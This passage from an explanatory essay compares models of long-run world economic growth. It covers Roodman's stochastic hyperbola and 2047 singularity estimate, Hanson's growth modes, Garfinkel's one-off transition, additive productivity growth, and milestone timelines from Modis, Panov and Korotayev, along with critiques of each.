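As population growth slowed, income per person kept rising, so total output slowed much less. This is one reason the failed population forecast does not settle whether growth follows an accelerating curve. Roodman worked mainly with gross world product (GWP), which he considers a better indicator than population of how much a society can innovate.

Roodman also wanted a model that allowed for chance events. If an economy's growth rate depends on its size, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds up everything that follows. Kremer and others had fitted a smooth equation and treated each departure from it as a separate error, which ignores how a shock affects later growth. That method also handles uneven gaps between observations poorly, and in Roodman's data the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last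 two are nine years apart. He also hoped that in a model with randomness, infinite output might be possible rather than inevitable.

His equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) is the growth equation from the first section. The term δ·Y adds a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the loss from knowledge being forgotten or tools wearing out. The last term is the random shock, where dW is a tiny random step up or down and σ sets the typical size of the shocks.

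Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. Replacing Y with Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists already use, so he could calculate the probability of any level of GWP at any later date. But B now controls both the trend and the shocks, and he warns that the model may misjudge how random history was.

To simulate a history, a computer starts with a GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. It calculates the expected growth over a short step (a tenth of a year in one test), adds a random draw and records the new GWP. That figure sets the expected growth for the next step, so the effects of early random draws compound. In a set of 20 simulated histories, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not exploded by 5000 CE.

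Roodman's equation gives the probability of reaching each observed level from the previous one. To fit the model, he looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the actual sequence most probable, giving the most ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He tested the method on simulated histories in which B was known to be 0.55. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method.

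### The 2047 estimate

For GWP since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46%. A statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth in favour of this model. Starting from the GWP of 2019, half of the simulated paths explode by 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median date is 16 years either side. The probability that a path never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

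The probability is that small because, once the economy is as large as it was in 2019, the model's growth term is so much bigger than the shocks that almost no run of bad luck can reverse the growth. Roodman points out that his simulations allow for random events and imprecise estimates of the four parameters, but not for the chance that the equation itself has the wrong form.

The result also depends on the starting point. When Roodman fitted the model to a series going back to 1 million BCE, a path starting at that date had a 98% chance of never taking off. He suggests that either humanity was very lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, and he says it is surely incomplete.

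The table shows how the estimates change with the data.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
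| Population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |
| GWP per person from 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 |
| Output per person in France from 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 |

Roodman only "mildly" prefers the first row. He starts in 10,000 BCE because by then language had changed how ideas spread, and he uses one figure per decade because annual data include short-term ups and downs that can lower B. Both choices are reasonable, but so are others that move the date by up to 26 years.

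The population and income rows cannot both be right if the first row is. If income per person became infinite in 2028, GWP would too. Roodman considers the model less suitable for these two series, and the income fits are visibly poor. When he runs the model forward from 10,000 BCE, the median path for income per person explodes before 6000 BCE.

He also tested whether errors in the ancient data could distort the result. Lowering all the early GWP figures, by up to 63% for the oldest, moved the median date to 2050, and raising them by a similar ratio moved it to 2043. These shifts suggest that errors pushing all the early figures in the same direction would have little effect on the result. The test does not cover a large error in a single figure, such as the population in year 1.

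Recent data make more difference. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, to compare it with DeLong's, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data made the median 16 years later. With DeLong's series, which also ended in 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

### Testing the model against its own past

On the chart with two logarithmic axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples on a straight line. Roodman wanted to know whether they were ordinary fluctuations. To test this for 1820, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated many paths from there to 1820, and checked where the actual figure fell among them. He did the same for other dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data.

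Actual GWP in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included some of the fast growth of the industrial era. All four figures from 1990 onward were at low percentiles. In a related check using the fit to the whole series, Roodman found that the percentiles had fallen steadily since 1960.

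If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly, and a high percentile would be as likely to follow a low one as another high one. For any three given dates, the chance that all three would be above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. A test on the full fit rejects the hypothesis that the percentiles are independent (p = 0.007). A second test finds no clear sign that they are unevenly spread, but Roodman notes that 35 observations may be too few to detect unevenness.

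The misses are connected. The economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier record implied. Including that growth in the data probably made the fitted curve steeper, and the late twentieth century then fell short of it. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model implies. The model's shocks are independent from one moment to the next, so they cannot easily produce a century of fast growth followed by decades of slow growth.

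### Growth since 2019

A simple calculation shows how far the economy already was from the fitted path when the data ended. This is arithmetic on the noise-free equation, with the shocks and the small δ term left out. The time to infinity is 1/(B × growth rate), so a singularity in 2047 with B = 0.55 requires growth in 2019 of

1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5% a year

In Roodman's own series, GWP grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by an average of 3.6% a year from 2010, roughly half the required rate. Putting his estimates of s and B into the equation gives a similar required rate, about 7%. Even a singularity in 2063, at the late end of his range, would require 4.1%. A fit can miss its last point this badly because the final decade is only one of the observations it has to balance over 12,000 years.

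The gap has since grown. On the noise-free path to 2047, GWP rises by 43% between 2019 and 2024 and by 69% between 2019 and 2026. Actual world output shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic, rebounded in 2021, and then grew by a little over 3% a year, which left it only about 15% above its 2019 level in 2024. The model allows for shocks like the pandemic, so the lost output of 2020 is not strong evidence against it. The growth rate afterwards is better evidence, because on this path an economy 15% larger than in 2019 should have been growing by about 7% a year.

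One can also keep B at 0.55 and start from the actual growth rate. Average growth of 3.6% up to 2019 puts the singularity in about 2070, while growth of 3% in 2024 puts it in about 2085, so the projected date is getting later, as it is with population.

### What a fitted curve can establish

Roodman's test rejects exponential growth in all four of his GWP samples, but it compares hyperbolic growth only with a single exponential. So it does not show that a hyperbola fits better than a series of separate eras or a double exponential, both of which also accelerate.

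The date is even harder to estimate, because a change in the exponent can offset a change in the date. Yakovenko describes an earlier study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 to population data up to 2000. All three gave decent fits, and the exponent had to change by only about 13% in either direction.

There is also only one world history to fit. Roodman considered using regions that developed separately, which could provide independent tests, but Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and the figures for the Americas before European contact and for sub-Saharan Africa are too few and uncertain. With a single series in which size and time increase together, a curve cannot show that size caused the acceleration, because something else that developed over the same millennia, such as writing or trade, might have caused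 it. Evidence about mechanisms is needed to show that size was the cause.

Roodman defends the exercise as an "outside view", a forecast based on the general pattern of the past rather than the details of the present. Those details suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually run out of room to catch up. He thinks that forecast is too confident. Economists' standard models produce steady growth largely because they assume that technology and population grow steadily, and when he lets output affect both, the models tend to explode or collapse. He adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the current one could be a pause of a century or so.

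The data cannot rule out such a pause. But a pause that began in the 1960s has already taken the economy off the path that leads to 2047, so the idea of a pause does not support that date. It supports the weaker claim that the steady growth of recent decades may not last. Roodman similarly interprets the infinities as a sign that growth is unstable and could either surge or collapse.

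## Fitting separate eras and steps instead

Roodman's curve underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it since about 1960. Dividing history into separate eras might explain both errors. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, splits the past into eras of steady growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Garfinkel suspects that growth changed character once, around the Industrial Revolution. The economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity rises by the same amount each year, except for rare changes in that amount. These ideas lead to forecasts ranging from an economy that doubles in weeks to growth that fades toward zero.

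### Hanson's growth modes

Historians often divide the past into growth modes, long eras with a roughly constant growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) expressed this idea as a formula. He used DeLong's series for world output but replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates, for a total of 54 data points from 2 million BCE to 2000.

His simplest model adds several exponentials together, one for each mode. Every mode exists from the start and grows at its own constant rate, but a fast one that starts out tiny barely affects the total for a long time. Suppose an old sector produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while a new one produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. After 50 years the new sector is still only 1% of the total. After about 150 years it is half, and 50 years later it is 90%. By then the growth rate of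 the whole economy has risen from under 0.1% a year to more than 4%, though neither sector's growth rate has changed.

Hanson needed four exponentials to get a good fit this way. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, was hard to interpret and seemed to be there only to make the change from farming to industry slow enough. He preferred a formula with three modes and an adjustable transition between each pair:

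combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how sharp the transition is. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. The combined growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and raising a makes the weight shift faster to the new mode as that mode grows.

Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, so farming has 90% of the weight once its output is 2.5 times that of hunting. He interprets this as farming replacing hunting, since the two competed for land and labour. For the change to industry, *a* is only 0.094, which makes the transition extremely gradual. He takes this to mean that farming and industry helped each other.

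| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The brain size row comes from fossils and does not measure economic output. Hanson included it because he thought growth in brain size was the relevant trend before humans spread.

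The three-mode model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the plain sum. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison favours Hanson's models because they have eight parameters, while a hyperbola has at most three. If the 54 data points were independent measurements, five extra parameters would not normally cut the error to a sixth, but most of the ancient points derive from the same few guesses.

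The hunting mode has the weakest support. It depends on population estimates of about 10,000 in 2 million BCE, half a million in 750,000 BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE. The middle figure is the 1984 estimate that Roodman questioned. The inputs to that estimate imply a much higher figure, which would mean that the population fell over the next 740,000 years instead of doubling three times.

### How the model has done since 2000

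A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. To explain this, Hanson argues that the world was still in the middle of a long transition in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years.

That explanation implies that growth will keep rising without any new mode. Hanson's formula gives growth of 5.1% a year in 2000, 5.9% in 2026 and 8% in 2100, and industry does not get 90% of the weight until about 2230. The formula also implies that output grew by a factor of 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, and the plain sum implies a factor of 2.4, but in Roodman's series output only doubled. Hanson's models therefore overestimate recent growth, as does the hyperbola they were meant to improve on.

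Hanson's own test of the plain sum went better. When he refitted it using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and the actual increase was 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, so he concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

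### A next mode that doubles in weeks

To forecast a fourth economic mode, Hanson assumes that future transitions will resemble past ones in how much faster the new mode is and how much the economy grows before it arrives. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

The date of the next mode is less clear. Hunting doubled world output 8.9 times, and farming doubled it 7.6 times. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976. If it had lasted for as many as hunting, the date would have been 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072. Hanson also counted only the growth of the industrial part of the economy after it became dominant, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

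Hanson sketches what the change might look like if it first became noticeable in 2041. In that year the new mode would raise the growth rate by only 6%, for example from 5% to 5.3%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. He mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause.

The three doubling times are close together, which Hanson calls "a remarkably precise estimate". But they come from only two transitions between economic modes and one from a trend in animal brains. They also depend on the choice of formula. The plain sum fits almost as well, and with it the same method gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A doubling time of four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, which is fast by any historical standard but too slow to transform the economy in a few months.

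Hanson's published forecasts have varied accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted to a mailing list in June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time measured in days. He later settled on a month or less in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he expected the change to take under five years and to come within a century or so.

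In the blog post he also proposes a test that can be run now. If transitions are alike, growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. He cites archaeologists who found that people in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than experts had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan had objects typical of much later sites. These finds show that some techniques are old, but they don't measure growth. They also fit poorly with the fitted formula, in which the weight on farming goes from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years.

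### The Industrial Revolution as a one-off change

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel contrasts two accounts of the last ten thousand years. In the first, the same process has operated since farming began. Larger populations produce more ideas, and growth gradually speeds up. In the second, a barrier fell or a new feedback loop began around the Industrial Revolution, and the economy moved from slow to fast growth over a few centuries. He leans toward the second account, which does not require steady growth beforehand. He thinks growth within each earlier era was probably uneven, with a rough upper limit.

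Gradual acceleration and a single jump in growth are hard to tell apart statistically. Suppose the economy did not grow at all before 1700 and grew steadily at 2% a year afterwards. It would be small when growth was zero and large when growth was 2%, so fitting the growth equation to the whole period would give a scale exponent B above 0. The fit would look hyperbolic even though growth changed only once. Only the data from before the change can show whether growth was already speeding up.

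Garfinkel therefore fitted the equation to population from 10,000 BCE and added later dates one at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until about 1750. When he gave more weight to longer intervals, B was significantly above 0 for most of the record, but this result depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that interval, the acceleration again became clear only around the Industrial Revolution. He puts little trust in either result because the data are poor.

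Garfinkel also cites historical evidence. Britain and its neighbours produced most of the important inventions of the Industrial Revolution, while China, with about 30 times Britain's population, made little technological progress then. If population were the main cause of growth, we would expect China to have been ahead. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, so something other than size can hold growth down for decades. Garfinkel thinks something similar may have held back every country in earlier centuries.

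These comparisons are good evidence against size as the only cause, but weaker evidence against a world trend. Ideas spread between countries, and a trend in the world total does not determine which country's growth speeds up first.

### The debate with Christiano and Roodman

Christiano and Roodman both replied to Garfinkel. They agreed that the early data are bad but disagreed about what to believe as a result.

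Christiano first argued that a series of three exponentials has more parameters than Roodman's model, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Each extra parameter could also have taken many values, which makes any particular set of values less likely before seeing the data. Garfinkel was not persuaded that the simpler model deserved such an advantage. Economic history seemed so varied to him that he would be surprised if one variable, a noise term and a few constants described it well.

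Roodman thought that nobody could judge the fit without saying how the errors should behave. If a model is a curve plus an unspecified error, even a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline fits, because the error makes up the difference. Statisticians usually require errors to be independent of one another. Both smooth and stepped models fall short of that standard, since Hanson's errors come in waves of roughly 500 to 1,500 years and the errors in Roodman's own model are also correlated.

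Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about which account was more plausible before looking at the data. Christiano argued that people take three exponentials seriously only because of a traditional belief that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden. He said Garfinkel could not dismiss old population figures as guesswork and then rely on folklore of the same quality. Garfinkel conceded that the evidence behind historians' narratives is "far from great", but he thought that foragers, farmers and industrial societies differ too much for one process to cover them all. For example, foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals.

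Christiano accepted that the start of farming might have been a real break, because farmed food can overtake foraged food. He saw no equivalent for industry. Garfinkel had listed seven ways pre-industrial economies differed from later ones, including transport, education, finance and attitudes to commerce. Christiano replied that if seven separate things matter, they should change at different times and produce gradual growth, unless something made them change together. Garfinkel answered that one can observe that they changed together without knowing why. This is true, but the argument then rests entirely on historical evidence that the changes coincided, which is itself disputed.

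Christiano's best evidence was from after 1500, where the data are better. Constant growth followed by a jump to faster constant growth fits those centuries badly. In Roodman's series, output growth sped up after 1820 and again after 1950. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries could take almost any shape. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population in Europe and Asia after 1500, which he regarded as a one-off event. Hanson's formula can match the gradual rise, but only by stretching the transition to industry across more than four hundred years. Whether to call such a long transition a step or a gradual acceleration is partly a question of wording.

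Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, as Kremer claimed. Roodman objected that any B above 0 leads to a singularity, and that his own estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and added that, with accurate data, he would want an estimate for the period before 1700 that was not significantly below 0.5. His actual range, about −0.2 to 0.5, is borderline by that standard. It is evidence against Kremer's version of the hypothesis, but little evidence for or against Roodman's.

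Roodman's last argument was that separate eras don't necessarily avoid a singularity, because if Hanson's pattern continued, ever faster modes would follow one another. If each mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before, a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks ends after 16 weeks. In the next mode, the economy doubles in just over two hours, and the mode ends within a day. In the one after that, it doubles in less than a minute. Infinitely many modes would fit into about 16 weeks from the start of the two-week mode.

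Hanson's steps in effect follow a hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the move to farming, which gives an average B of 7.9/8.9, or 0.89. The same calculation for farming and industry gives 0.95. Both are higher than Roodman's estimate for the smooth curve. Hanson considers an infinite series of modes unreasonable and expects physical limits to end the series.

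Whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps therefore matters less for the future than whether more steps will come. Roodman came to agree that accelerations may be episodic, and saw a significant chance that all of them are in the past. He also objected to the theory behind Hanson's sum. Taken literally, the theory requires the industrial economy to have existed since the time of our ape-like ancestors, growing unnoticed. With a doubling time of 15 years, it would have been too small to support one person until roughly the fifteenth century.

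If growth has jumped twice, Garfinkel wrote, a forecaster who knew nothing else should probably give more than even odds to at least one further jump. He did not conclude that growth will stay steady. Christiano's reading of history was "maybe, maybe not", which he considered a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. None of them derived a date from the stepped models.

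### Constant additions to productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital used do not explain. Economists use it as a proxy for technology, and since the 1950s they have nearly always assumed that it grows exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, proposed that TFP grows linearly. Linear growth corresponds to B = −1 in the growth equation from the first section, because the yearly gain is then the same at every size.

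Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, illustrate this with the United States. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% by 1987, when TFP had doubled, and 1% by 2007. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has long puzzled economists needs no explanation, because the yearly gains never shrank.

A single straight line does not fit longer periods, so Philippon lets the size of the yearly gain change occasionally. He finds that the gain increased in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. He connects the last increase to electricity, which factories had widely adopted by then. The percentage growth rate jumps at each increase and then declines until the next one.

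Jones and colleagues compared the two models using US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out most of the Second World War. For each year, they gave both models only the TFP figures up to that date and had them forecast TFP ten years later. Each forecast assigned probabilities to a range of values, and a model scored well if it had given the actual value a high probability. Both models could also revise their estimates of the yearly gain, whether absolute or percentage, as new data arrived.

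The researchers added up the scores on a logarithmic scale and used the difference, D, to update the probability of the additive model from a starting value of 10%:

probability = 0.1 · e^(D/4) / (0.1 · e^(D/4) + 0.9)

Dividing D by 4 makes the result respond less to short runs of good or bad forecasts. A D of 20 then raises the probability of the additive model from 10% to 94%. In the US data, that probability stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and then climbed to nearly 100%. The typical error of the additive model's central forecasts was about a third smaller than the exponential model's.

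The additive model also had smaller errors in all but one of 23 countries with data since 1950. TFP in Taiwan and South Korea followed nearly straight lines even during their fastest development, but China's record was ambiguous because its growth changed so much around 1980. Professional forecasters seem to agree in practice, as their ten-year productivity forecasts since 1992 are closer to the additive model.

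This is strong evidence that percentage growth in TFP has been falling. It is weaker evidence that the yearly gains are exactly constant, because the test includes only two models. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upward more gently than an exponential. In a newer version, they call US growth "conditionally additive" and describe the international data as consistent with the model.

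The test is also reliable only between steps. Neither model predicted the increase of the 1930s. When the researchers re-estimated the models year by year, the evidence for exponential growth was strongest around 1950, so a test run then would have favored the model that later did worse.

*Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a Roots of Progress blog post on Philippon's paper, raises the most serious objection on the question of a singularity. Philippon suggests that steps occur at random, with a chance of about 0.5% to 1% each year. But if growth has sped up over thousands of years, steps must have become larger or more frequent. The model doesn't explain why, and it has no theory of how large steps should be. The post also asks why computers have not caused a step. The gaps between the known steps were about 180 and 100 years, and 96 years have passed since 1930, so the next one is not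 obviously late.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different worry in Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022), which is that the model fits TFP better than it fits output growth. Better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, so output rises faster than TFP. In the standard model that Jones and colleagues use, if capital receives a third of income, output per hour is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5, so doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by about 2.8. With additive TFP growth, the yearly gains in output per hour get larger over time, but its percentage growth still falls along with that of TFP. World output also depends on population and on poorer countries catching up, which the additive model leaves out.

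### Forecasts for this century

The additive model predicts slow growth even if another step comes. Without a new step, US TFP growth falls from 0.84% in 2026 to 0.52% in 2100. At Philippon's suggested odds, the chance of at least one new step before 2100 is between 31% and 52%. In the estimates by Jones and colleagues, the yearly gain grew to about three and a half times its earlier size between the 1920s and 1950. A step that large today would raise TFP growth to about 3% a year, after which it would decline again. For AI to cause explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, its effect would therefore have to be much bigger than that of electrification.

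The table compares the models. Its figures for Hanson's model without a new mode and for additive growth are projections from the published estimates.

| Model | Growth this century | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Single hyperbola (Roodman) | Infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated paths | Vertical asymptote |
| Growth modes, no new mode (Hanson) | World output growth rises to about 8% a year by 2100 | Steady growth of 11.6% a year |
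| Growth modes, one new mode (Hanson) | World output doubles every few weeks, or every few years on the plain sum | A finite burst, or a singularity if modes keep coming |
| One-off transition (Garfinkel) | No set rate, and another jump is possible at an unknown date | Depends on whether growth jumps again |
| Additive growth, no new step (Jones and colleagues) | US TFP growth falls to about 0.5% a year by 2100 | No ceiling, but percentage growth falls toward zero |
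| Additive growth, step like that of the 1930s (Jones and colleagues) | US TFP growth jumps to about 3% a year, then declines | The same, from a higher level |

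## Timelines of major inventions

Another kind of historical evidence uses only dates, rather than the rough estimates of population and output that the fits depend on. Ray Kurzweil and others list the most important events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the Internet, and measure the gaps between them. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades, and Kurzweil expects the trend to lead to a technological singularity around 2045.

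### How the charts are made

Kurzweil's chart plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic axes. For example, one list puts the Renaissance 539 years ago and the Industrial Revolution 225 years ago, so the Renaissance appears at 539 on the horizontal axis and 314 on the vertical. The points fall close to a straight line sloping down toward the present, and Kurzweil infers that major changes are arriving at an exponentially increasing rate.

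The dates in one version of the chart come from Modis, the physicist who argues that exponential growth always turns into an S-curve. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 302 dates from 13 lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and an encyclopedia's history of life. He sorted the dates into time periods that get longer the further back they go, each chosen to contain one cluster of dates. Each cluster became one milestone, giving him 28 from the Big Bang to the Internet.

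Taking one milestone from each period can itself make progress appear to accelerate, because if each period is about half as long as the one before it, the gaps between milestones will also roughly halve. Modis says he based the periods on clusters in the data, but he still had to decide what counted as a cluster.

The recent dates are the weakest. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its dates were too coarse to be much use, so Modis relied on his own list, which he later described as "my own guesses". He also acknowledged that one of the other lists was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

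The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the number of revolutions per year, calculated as 1 divided by the number of years between one revolution and the next, so the curve rises as change speeds up.

### Korotayev's hyperbolas

Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, used Panov's measure to fit a curve to each list. For Modis's milestones, without the Big Bang, the result was

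milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

where t is the year. For Panov's list, the top number was 1.886, the singularity date 2027 and the exponent 1.01. Both fits had an R² of about 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. An exponential curve fitted to Modis's milestones had an R² of only 0.28, so Kurzweil's data follow a hyperbola, although he calls the trend exponential.

Because the exponent is almost exactly 1 and the numerator is about 2, each gap is about half the time remaining until the singularity. Modis's dates fit this pattern. If the singularity is in 2029, the time remaining divided by the gap averages 2.0 and ranges from 1.3 to 3.0.

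However, the high R² does little to establish the date. The milestones span ten billion years, so moving the singularity by a few decades affects only the last few points. With the exponent held at 1, the fit to Modis's milestones has an R² of 0.9989 for a singularity in 2029, 0.9986 for 2000 and 0.9981 for 2100.

Other methods give quite different dates for the same lists. *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) uses curves that pass exactly through the last measured gap, which gives that gap a large influence.

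| Who fitted the curve | Singularity from Modis's list | Singularity from Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| The list's own compiler | About 2022 | 2004 |
| Korotayev | 2029 | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 years | 2016 ± 3 years |

The 2058 date also contains an error. Modis counted his dates back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted them back from 2020. Correcting this moves their singularity to about 2038.

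They argue that the singularity disappears anyway if one calculates the milestones one at a time instead of using a smooth curve. On their dates, the next two milestones then come in 2045 and 2065, and the second falls after the singularity date of 2058. But each gap is about two-thirds as long as the last, so infinitely many milestones still fit in before about 2103, and the singularity is only delayed.

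### How memory can create acceleration

The main objection to all these charts is that people know more about recent events. Modis raised it after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. If people forget events over time, he wrote, that alone "would suffice" to explain the pattern in his data.

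Suppose, for example, that people have made one important invention every 25 years for thousands of years, so the true rate of change is constant. Suppose also that the share of inventions people remember halves each time their age doubles. Someone compiling a timeline today would then list one invention from each row of this table.

| Years ago | Inventions made | Share remembered | Age of the one on the list (years) | Years until the next one on the list |
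|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600–3,200 | 64 | 1/64 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 800–1,600 | 32 | 1/32 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 400–800 | 16 | 1/16 | 800 | 400 |
| 200–400 | 8 | 1/8 | 400 | 200 |
| 100–200 | 4 | 1/4 | 200 | 100 |
| 50–100 | 2 | 1/2 | 100 | – |

The gaps between listed inventions halve each time, even though the rate of invention has not increased. The number of listed inventions per year is 2 divided by the number of years before the present, which is almost exactly Korotayev's formula with the singularity at the present day. Someone with the same kind of memory who compiled the list in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

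Forgetting is only one possible reason that timelines list fewer events from the distant past. Older evidence is more likely to have been lost, and compilers may group distant events together. Modis's milestone at 430 million years ago, for example, combines the first vertebrates, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. Compilers also choose events that led to people like themselves, and these naturally become more frequent closer to the present.

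Nobody has measured how fast historical memory fades, so the example doesn't prove that the real rate of change was constant. A timeline shows only the true rate of important events multiplied by the share that people remember. Korotayev's curve could therefore come from real hyperbolic acceleration with perfect memory, a constant rate with fading memory, or some mixture. Population estimates provide separate evidence that growth was slower before farming than after it, so some of the acceleration is probably real.

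### Do independent lists remove the bias?

Korotayev doubted many of the milestones and dates in Modis's and Panov's lists, and began to take the lists seriously only when he found that they gave nearly the same equation. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and had no sources in common. Most of Panov's sources were Russian. Their lists also differ considerably. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both, and between 400 million and 150,000 years ago Modis has ten milestones where Panov has seven.

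This is a good answer to the worry that one person picked events to fit a curve, but it does not address a bias that both compilers share. Suppose a second person in the made-up example remembers different inventions, from 2,400, 1,200, 600, 300, 150 and 75 years ago. The two lists have no invention in common, yet both give a rate of 2 divided by the age. If everyone's memory fades in the same way, independent lists should produce the same curve even when they contain different events.

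A better test would compare lists compiled at different times. Later lists should give later dates for the singularity if it is an effect of fading memory, but roughly the same date if it is real. There is little evidence available. Korotayev mentions that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated two dates for a singularity in human history. One was 1921, only 12 years ahead, which fits the fading-memory explanation, but the other was 2025.

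Korotayev finds further support in the 1960 doomsday equation for world population, which has the same form and nearly the same date. He accepts that the closeness of the dates is largely coincidence. Bellina and colleagues object that the 1960 equation gives the size of the population, while Korotayev's gives the rate at which milestones occur. Between 100 and 10 years before the singularity, the population on the 1960 curve grows tenfold, while Korotayev's curve adds only about five milestones to the couple of dozen already on the list.

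### Modis's opposite conclusion

Modis thinks the same data show that change is about to slow down. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time gap before the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. Nobody measures complexity separately, so when he says the growth of complexity has peaked, he means the gaps have stopped shrinking.

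He then plotted this quantity against each milestone's number on the list instead of its date. If every gap is shorter than the last by the same factor, this plot is exponential, although against calendar time it would be a hyperbola. He compared the exponential with the slope of a logistic curve, which rises to a peak and then falls. The logistic slope fitted slightly better and peaked around 1990. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same milestones could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

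In the 2002 paper, the logistic curve predicted the next three milestones in about 2038, 2083 and 2152. The exponential curve predicted them in about 2008, 2015 and 2018, with infinitely many milestones by about 2022. Modis later changed the first two logistic dates to 2033 and 2078, apparently because he counted from the Internet milestone in 1995 instead of from 2000.

In a later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote that none of the three milestones in his exponential forecast had appeared. He still expected the next milestone around 2033, the date in his logistic forecast, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026)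 dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and 15 years later than the exponential one.

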